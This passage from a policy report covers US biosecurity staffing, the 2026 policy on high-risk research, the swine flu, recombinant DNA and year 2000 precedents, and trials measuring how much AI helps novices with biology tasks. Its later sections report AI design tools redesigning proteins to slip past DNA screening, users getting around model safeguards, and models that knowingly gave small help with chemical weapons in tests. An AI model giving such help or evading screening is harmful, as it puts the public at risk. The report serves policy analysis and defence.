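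The White House also removed everyone from the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Staff hired during an outbreak can help manage it, but they missed the chance to write plans and get to know the people they will work with before it began. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He is not a neutral judge of his own office, but he is well placed to know what it did.

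Spending has fallen less sharply than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in the first year of Trump's second term. The administration has proposed further cuts. The council complained that reorganizations had made the budget harder to follow, so the decline is difficult to measure precisely.

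The staff cuts probably contributed to the delay in the screening policy, since somebody has to draft a policy and get a dozen agencies to agree to it. But the administration's priorities may have mattered as much. Its officials spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development and became more interested in oversight in spring 2026, after new models proved able to break into computer networks. A large White House team did not guarantee results either, since the Biden administration had one and still left office without the standards and tests that Biden's order had called for.

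### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Trump's order of May 2025 also led to new limits on what scientists may study with federal money. OSTP approved the resulting policy on July 20, 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the policy replaces a 2024 policy from the Biden administration. It ends funding for certain research abroad that lacks adequate oversight and for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that change a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous".

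Scientists do gain-of-function experiments to learn how a pathogen might evolve and how to defend against it. Critics think some of these experiments could start the kind of pandemic they are meant to help prevent. The subject became more contentious after COVID-19, because the Trump administration believes the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work.

The earlier rules applied to a limited list of regulated pathogens. Writing for a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy instead considers the possible consequences of an experiment. A list is easy to apply but can miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism. A standard based on consequences can cover that experiment, but reviewers may disagree about whether it applies, and scientists may not know in advance what they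 are allowed to do.

Even some researchers who favor tighter rules feared that the vague wording would add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Others told reporters that it could obstruct legitimate work. Researchers, universities and funding agencies must each attest that a project is not in a prohibited category, so a cautious university might turn down a useful study rather than risk a wrong attestation.

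The administration, by contrast, considers the policy clear. ASPR describes it as a single standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and says it does not prohibit work on vaccines and other countermeasures. An independent body is to review potentially dangerous projects. Its early decisions could settle much of the argument if it publishes enough detail for other scientists to learn from them.

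The policy places few limits on the use of AI. Scientists may still use computers to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The restrictions begin when a project includes plans to make the organism. OSTP will also set up a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. As with DNA screening, the government intervenes mainly at the stage where a design is turned into physical material.

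### Would a law have lasted longer?

Executive action was faster than legislation. OSTP published its framework six months after Biden's AI order, and the first requirements were due a year later. Screening bills have been before Congress since July 2023, but none has passed.

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, as Trump did, while repealing a law takes a vote of Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), made this argument in urging Congress to put screening into law and prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". Companies have less reason to invest in screening if they expect the next president to drop the requirement. The November policy has the same weakness because any future administration can rewrite it, and it calls for a review at least every four years.

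A law would also make deadlines easier to enforce. Executive orders routinely state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so nobody could sue when OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline. But when the FDA postponed its review of e-cigarettes, health groups could sue because Congress had required the review, and a judge set a new date. The case took more than a year, and teenage vaping rose sharply in the meantime. An administration that disliked a screening law could similarly delay carrying it out.

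In the 2004 smallpox law, Congress wrote a scientific definition into a criminal statute and got it wrong, which is a strong argument for caution. S. 3741 would avoid that mistake by leaving the list of sequences to the Commerce Department, which could quickly add new ones provisionally. Its two-year deadline for updates is also much shorter than the thirteen years HHS took to revise its voluntary guidance.

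A law is much less effective at protecting staff. Congress created the pandemic office in a law passed in December 2022, and the White House emptied it anyway. Congress can require an office to exist, but it cannot easily make a president fill it with experienced people or listen to them. Keeping career scientists at NIST and HHS might do more for continuity than enlarging a White House team, because fewer career scientists leave when the president does, though they are still vulnerable to budget cuts.

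A screening law would therefore probably have kept the basic requirement in force after the presidency changed in 2025, and only a law could have covered all private buyers. But it would not have paid for the work. If Congress passes S. 3741 without giving NIST money to test sellers, companies could be permanently required to screen but have little chance of being inspected.

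## When the government acted early: recombinant DNA, swine flu and the year 2000 bug

In the main cases so far, the federal government either acted late or found that its preparations did not work. Those cases help explain how delays happen, but they cannot show that early action works, because selection bias leaves no early responses to compare them with. As an argument for planning ahead, Markey's statement that the government "has fallen behind before" has the same weakness.

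A fair test would include four kinds of cases, since a government can act on a warning or ignore it, and the danger can turn out to be real or not. People remember late responses to real dangers because they leave victims. When a government acts early and no disaster follows, it is often hard to tell whether the action prevented one or there was never going to be one. Hardly anyone remembers warnings that officials ignored without harm.

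The federal government acted early in three well-known cases. In the 1970s it restricted experiments with recombinant DNA before they had harmed anyone, and it vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread. In the 1990s it repaired its computers because many of them could not handle dates in the year 2000. Three cases are too few to show how often early action succeeds, and famous cases may not be typical. They do show the possible downsides of acting early, and how much the outcome depends on whether officials can change course.

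### Recombinant DNA: strict rules that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They could put this combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it every time they divided. Scientists later used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to do this work, using DNA from a virus linked to tumors. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, because it also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be sure that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973, other scientists had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at a conference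 that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that all of them observed the pause.

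In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to end the pause in some recombinant DNA research. Most agreed that the research should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their guiding principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The rules would be strictest at first, when scientists knew least, and would change as they learned more. A few experiments would have to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

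The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the principle into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 required air to flow into the laboratory so that germs would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered before leaving.
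- **Biological containment** ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 used a standard strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists weakened the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm this.

Biological containment was important because it did not depend on every scientist being careful every day. If someone spilled a flask of weakened bacteria, the bacteria would probably die.

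Evidence soon emerged that the first rules were too strict. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, and an advisory committee would vote on it before NIH made the final decision. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

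The largest change came in July 1981, when NIH exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies. That year two scientists, one of whom had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). By 1983 thousands of laboratories had used the technique, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

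The guidelines therefore probably did not prevent a disaster, but they let research continue while scientists found out how dangerous it was. Leaded gasoline also stayed on sale while its risks were uncertain, but nobody did the follow-up research.

### Who set the rules, and who had to follow them

One criticism of Asilomar is that scientists decided which questions to consider. The conference statement deals with accidents, such as an infected laboratory worker or an escaped organism, and leaves out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering genes. The NIH advisory committee at first had 14 members, all scientists. It added two lay members in 1976, and in 1978 NIH expanded it to 25, including at least six with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Even the larger committee decided in June 1982 not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological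 weapons, because it thought a 1972 international treaty already prohibited it.

A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that outsiders might not have changed the safety rules much. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied it. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. Their recommendation is good evidence that the rules were reasonable, but it does not show that the scientists at Asilomar had asked all the right questions.

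The guidelines also did not bind private companies. At first they applied only to research that NIH supported, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Johnson reports that most companies chose to comply, and in 1980 NIH gave them a formal way to register their experiments. This voluntary system was never really tested, because the danger turned out to be small. The DNA screening policy of November 2026 has the same gap, and the danger it addresses may not turn out to be small.

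### Swine flu: two decisions tied together

In January 1976, Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill. Most had an ordinary flu, but on February 12 the CDC identified a different virus in four of them. One of the four had refused to go to the hospital and died after an overnight hike. The virus resembled a flu virus found in pigs and the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it was clearly passing between people.

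This was a reasonable cause for alarm because few people under 50 had any immunity to the virus, and new flu strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968. But by March, investigators had found no spread outside Fort Dix, either in the surrounding towns or abroad.

The timing put pressure on officials. Manufacturers, who grow flu vaccine in fertilized eggs, had just finished making the next season's supply. Unless they ordered more eggs soon, they could not make a swine flu vaccine in time for winter.

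On March 10, the CDC's outside advisers agreed that manufacturers should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but they did not decide whether anyone should get it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the health secretary commissioned, reports that most of the advisers put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but kept those estimates to themselves. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer.

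The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo recommending a plan to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He called the situation "go or no go" and wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year, though none of the advisers had made such a prediction.

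Sencer later blamed the health secretary's staff for bringing up the 1918 flu pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) says that the CDC had deliberately played it down. However, the 1918 death toll was the second fact in Sencer's memo.

President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24, and Congress provided about $135 million in April. Children turned out to need a different dose, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which Congress did in August. Vaccinations began on October 1, about three months late, with enough vaccine for only about 12 percent of the population. By then, no other outbreak of swine flu had appeared anywhere in the world.

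### The side effect

Some people who got the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. Officials suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination.

Guillain-Barré syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so the CDC had to find out whether there were more cases than usual. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reported 1,098 cases between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. The researchers compared the rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated adults and estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. A scientific review in 2003 reached a similar figure, according to the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*.

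That rate implies around 400 extra cases among 45 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths. GAO reported that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,300 claims against the government, seeking about $3.2 billion in total. The government had paid only 11 of those claims by then, for a total of about $36,600.

### Could they have waited?

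Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized Sencer for combining several decisions. The government had to order the vaccine within about two weeks because of the egg supply, but that deadline did not apply to the decision to vaccinate everyone. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they argue that officials could have made the vaccine, prepared to deliver it, and started vaccinating only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

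Neustadt and Fineberg also found that officials had no proper basis for reconsidering the plan. Sencer replied that the government had reviewed it in June, July and December. But nobody had written down its assumptions, such as one dose per person, few legal problems and strong support from the states, so reviewers had nothing to check events against. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have asked in March what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a GAO report, similarly recommended setting formal points for review whenever a decision rests on very little scientific data. It found that the health department never formally reconsidered the program, even though officials recognized that a pandemic became less likely as months passed without an outbreak.

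Officials had a serious argument against waiting. They estimated that distributing the vaccine, giving it and letting it take full effect would require at least three months. In past pandemics, major US outbreaks had begun less than six months after scientists first isolated the virus. Waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating might therefore have left too little time. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu scientist who advised the government, continued to defend immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar also thought it better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they conceded that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserved serious debate.

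The numbers partly support them. The 1968 pandemic killed about 27,500 Americans. Even a 2 percent chance of another like it amounts to an expected 550 deaths, far more than the side effect caused. The vaccine would have prevented only some of those deaths, but in March 1976 preparing for a pandemic was clearly better than doing nothing.

Starting to vaccinate in October is harder to justify, because by then the world had gone eight months without another outbreak. Some state officials who had doubted the plan told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months if the virus had returned. That estimate may be optimistic, but so was the official schedule, which the government had already missed.

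Waiting would not have saved much money, since the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the original $134 million estimate. But it would have avoided nearly all the harm from the side effect. It might also have protected the CDC's reputation, which had been unusually good. A network television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the agency had "lost its innocence". Sencer lost his job in February 1977.

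No other country chose mass vaccination. A World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 listed stockpiling as one of three options. Canada at first backed the American plan but later recommended vaccinating only selected groups. Other countries' caution is weak evidence that the United States was wrong, though, because an American official thought few of them could have made enough vaccine.

### The year 2000 bug: a known flaw and a fixed date

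To save memory, early programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year. Their programs might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. Banks, power companies, hospitals and government agencies all had such programs, many of them old and poorly documented.

Programmers had known about the year 2000 bug for decades, so the federal government was early only in that it finished before the deadline. GAO's 1997 guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* warned that every agency was at risk of widespread failures. It told agencies to list their "mission-critical" systems, those they needed to do their main work, and then to repair and test them.

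In February 1998, President Bill Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion to coordinate the work. He chose John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, to run it. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen joked that he might have been the only person willing to take the job. The council worked with agencies, states, companies and other governments.

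Progress was unusually easy to measure. Agencies regularly told the White House budget office how many of their mission-critical systems were ready, and a House subcommittee gave them letter grades. The budget office set a deadline of March 31, 1999, which left nine months for further testing. Agencies reported that about 92 percent of the systems had met it, and nearly all were ready by the end of the year. Agencies chose which systems were critical, so they could improve their percentages by dropping some from the list. But the January 1 date was fixed, and system failures would soon expose any agency that had exaggerated its readiness.

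The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on the year 2000 bug, and the country as a whole spent roughly $100 billion. When the date came, some systems failed, but most of the failures were minor and staff fixed them quickly. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credited this outcome to leadership, coordination between agencies, regular progress reports and oversight by both parties in Congress. GAO had been one of the overseers, so it had some interest in that conclusion.

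### Did countries that spent little do just as well?

Critics soon pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and spent far less, yet also had few serious failures. If the bug had been as dangerous as experts said, they argued, those countries should have had many more.

Defenders of the spending reply that some of these countries relied less on computers, or could more easily go back to doing things by hand. These countries also benefited from corrections made for American customers, because software companies could sell the same version everywhere. Starting late made the job cheaper for countries that could copy methods others had tested.

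There is also direct evidence that the bug could do harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000. About 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome, and the error went unnoticed for months.

The comparison between countries gives good reason to doubt that all the year 2000 repairs were necessary, though it does not show that they were pointless. Organizations could have left some unimportant systems alone and fixed them only if they failed. Comparing similar organizations that did and did not make repairs would give a better answer than comparing the United States with Russia, which differed in many other ways.

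### What made early action easier or harder

| | Recombinant DNA | Swine flu | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the threat | Unknown, with no evidence of harm | Most advisers privately thought 2 to 20 percent | The flaw was certain, but its effects were not |
| Fixed date | None | About two weeks to order vaccine | January 1, 2000 |
| Reversibility | High, since NIH could relax its rules | High for ordering vaccine, none for giving it | Low, since agencies could not recover the cost of repairs |
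| Cost of a false alarm | Some delayed research | About $135 million, around 400 illnesses and lost trust | Up to $8.5 billion in federal spending |

Of the three cases, the year 2000 program had the best conditions for early action. Programmers could find the flaw by reading the code, and the deadline gave officials and Congress a reason to act together. Few health threats have either advantage, so the program is a poor model for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning, though it is a good one for tracking progress.

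The recombinant DNA guidelines are more useful for that decision. Scientists knew very little about the risk in 1975, but they could risk making the rules too strict because they had planned from the start to revise them. The swine flu officials also faced an uncertain threat, and their first step, ordering vaccine, was just as easy to reverse. Their mistake was committing at the same time to a second step they could not undo.

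Writing a preparedness strategy is more like ordering vaccine than giving it to people. If the threat never arrives, the government has lost some staff time and can put the document away. The risk of a damaging false alarm comes from the actions that follow, so a strategy for AI threats would also need triggers for starting and stopping them.

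## What is known about AI and biological or chemical weapons

Markey and Budd's bill is based on the assumption that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers have mostly tested this by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without it. AI clearly helps beginners answer hard biology questions and write plans. There is much less evidence that it helps them carry out those plans in a laboratory, and the largest trial used models from mid-2025, which are now out of date.

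### The studies the sponsors cite

Sen. Ted Budd's February 2025 press release cites two studies as evidence of the danger. The first appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022, though the release dates it to 2019. The researchers took an AI system built to discover medicines and used it to look for poisons instead. In six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

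The experiment showed that a tool for avoiding toxic compounds can also find them quickly. But a computer only predicted the toxicity, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. An attacker would still have to get the ingredients, make the compound without being poisoned, and deliver it. Existing chemical weapons are lethal, so a shortage of designs was probably never the main obstacle.

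The second study came from a 2023 class exercise at MIT, in which students asked chatbots about viruses that could cause a pandemic. According to the press release, the study found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". The students' own claim, quoted in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, was more cautious. They wrote that AI "threatens to allow" untrained people to acquire and release such viruses. The chatbots did provide relevant information, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots added anything. No one tested whether the students could use the information in a laboratory.

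The press release also mentions a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, could give instructions for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, who runs the competing AI company Anthropic, said that month that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the think tank CSIS. A model without safeguards will answer such questions, but its answers may still be of little practical use.

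### Trials with beginners

In a 2024 controlled trial by the research organization RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists the result as no significant uplift. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbots were far weaker than today's.

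In 2025, people planning with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. An Anthropic trial of laboratory work that year found no evidence that AI improved performance, but it had only eight participants, far too few to settle the question.

Two larger trials followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a laboratory. The table lists both with three earlier trials.

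| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 beginners | Laboratory work | AI group did better, but with too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 beginners | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
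| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory work for eight weeks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

The computer-based trial, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found the clearest benefit. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could use several AI models at once. Researchers had human expert scores for four of the eight problem sets, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than when a beginner used them, so participants were not using them as effectively as possible. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

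Many of these problems were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and none involved hands-on laboratory work, so being four times as accurate on them does not make someone four times as likely to produce a weapon.

The laboratory trial came closer to the real task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific guidance. Their tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers had the AI models' safety filters turned off, so refusals cannot explain the result.

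Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Sixty-nine percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, a basic task, compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62 times, includes both no effect and a doubling.

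The trial was also too small to show much about the full sequence. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6 percent completion rate. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely for the models of that time.

Both the group using AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

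### Lack of skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. A chatbot can describe a technique, but it cannot give someone the manual skill to perform it or the experience to recognize when something has gone wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing the right materials, a decision people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which seemed to show that hands-on work was the problem.

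The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

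The reanalysis is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier. But the 29 participants who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice might not have raised the others to the same success rate. The reanalysis also tested the newer models without new participants.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger effects. It found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested this ability in a real laboratory. It also said that beginners with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning laboratory work with real materials. This is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which a few beginners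 succeeded with AI and a few without it.

Newer models know far more biology than most beginners need, but they still have trouble deciding what to do next in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI systems the records of 20 real projects and asked each system to choose the next step. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost as high. The systems interpreted past experiments well, and often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The test covered only drug discovery and genomics, and each system tried each project only once. Still, a beginner whose experiment has failed needs this kind of judgment and has no expert to provide the hint.

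AI can improve laboratory work when the goal is well defined. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine procedure 79 times as efficient. The test evaluated the model's ideas and did not show whether a beginner could have carried them out.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes the newest trial, which compared planning by beginners who used its Beam model with planning by others who used Kimi K3, another company's model. This comparison helps a developer judge whether a release would increase the risk beyond that from tools already available, but it cannot show how much either model helps beyond what the internet offers. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory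 trials of more capable models.

### People who already know some biology

Complete beginners may be the wrong people to test in trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize a bad answer. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an online forum post, argues that the help AI gives experts matters more than the help it gives beginners.

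AI models do well on tests meant for experts. According to CSIS, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems in April 2025. In the baselines for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience answered 38 percent of the biology questions and 48 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. Models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. The institute adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the support a human researcher can give in a laboratory.

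In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, involving 33 people, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This is stronger evidence of a threat than the beginners' results, because trained biologists already have some of the laboratory skill that beginners lack. But the trial covered only planning, so it did not measure whether AI would help the same people in a laboratory.

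### Biological design tools

Chatbots mostly help people use what scientists already know. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, propose new proteins, genes or genomes, so they could produce designs that no textbook describes.

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. The journal Science published the study in August 2026. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) explains that the researchers used a virus that cannot infect people, found in the sewers of Paris in 1935, as their template. They built the most promising designs, and some multiplied in bacteria.

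This showed that AI can design a complete working genome, at least for a simple virus. The template has only 11 genes and is among the most studied viruses, so the model had an unusually good starting point. Igiogbe also points out that producing a working design is different from understanding why it works. The difference matters less for misuse than for science, since an attacker needs only the result. But someone who doesn't understand a design will struggle to fix it when it fails, and has to build and test many candidates to find one that works.

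Design tools have greatly reduced the number of candidates that researchers must test. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) reports that about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. A small team can therefore now do work that once needed a large one. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, expects the necessary team size and budget to keep falling. Medical researchers benefit in the same way, and he thinks the tools will produce cures before they cause harm.

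Only a handful of design tools have any safeguards, according to CSIS. The makers of the first Evo model, an earlier version of the Arc Institute's system, left data on harmful viruses out of its training, but CSIS reports that users have been able to undo that protection.

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in Science that AI design tools could also redesign dangerous proteins so that some of the screening software DNA sellers use no longer recognized them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins. The work was done on computers, so it did not establish how many of the redesigned proteins would still have been harmful.

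The episode shows that defenders can find and fix a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, but the fix depended on a company choosing to look for the weakness. CSIS warns of a harder case, a new organism that resembles nothing on the government's lists, though it considers this well beyond the AI systems of 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that by September 2026, AI systems had outperformed the median human expert both at designing DNA fragments and at getting around order screening.

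### What AI companies have disclosed

Leading AI companies began raising their safeguards in 2025. That February, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. In July it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out multistep research with little supervision, and described the move as a precaution. Anthropic raised its level of protection for Claude Opus 4 after its trials found that the model notably helped people with planning.

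These decisions show that the companies took the danger seriously enough to adopt stricter filters, even though those filters also block legitimate researchers. The decisions are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because each company sets its own thresholds and calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

The companies have published less about chemical weapons. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that its models had sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests. This finding concerns the models' willingness to help and does not show that a person could have made a weapon with their help.

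In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases of real users whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and several had links to state research programs. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but did "not assert that they intended harm". All five projects could also have had a medical or defensive purpose.

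The amount of help varied. In one case, filters blocked the original requests and the users were banned, but they regained access within days and later got editorial help. A researcher studying bird flu could use only Anthropic's weaker models, which gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons.

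The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples". Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

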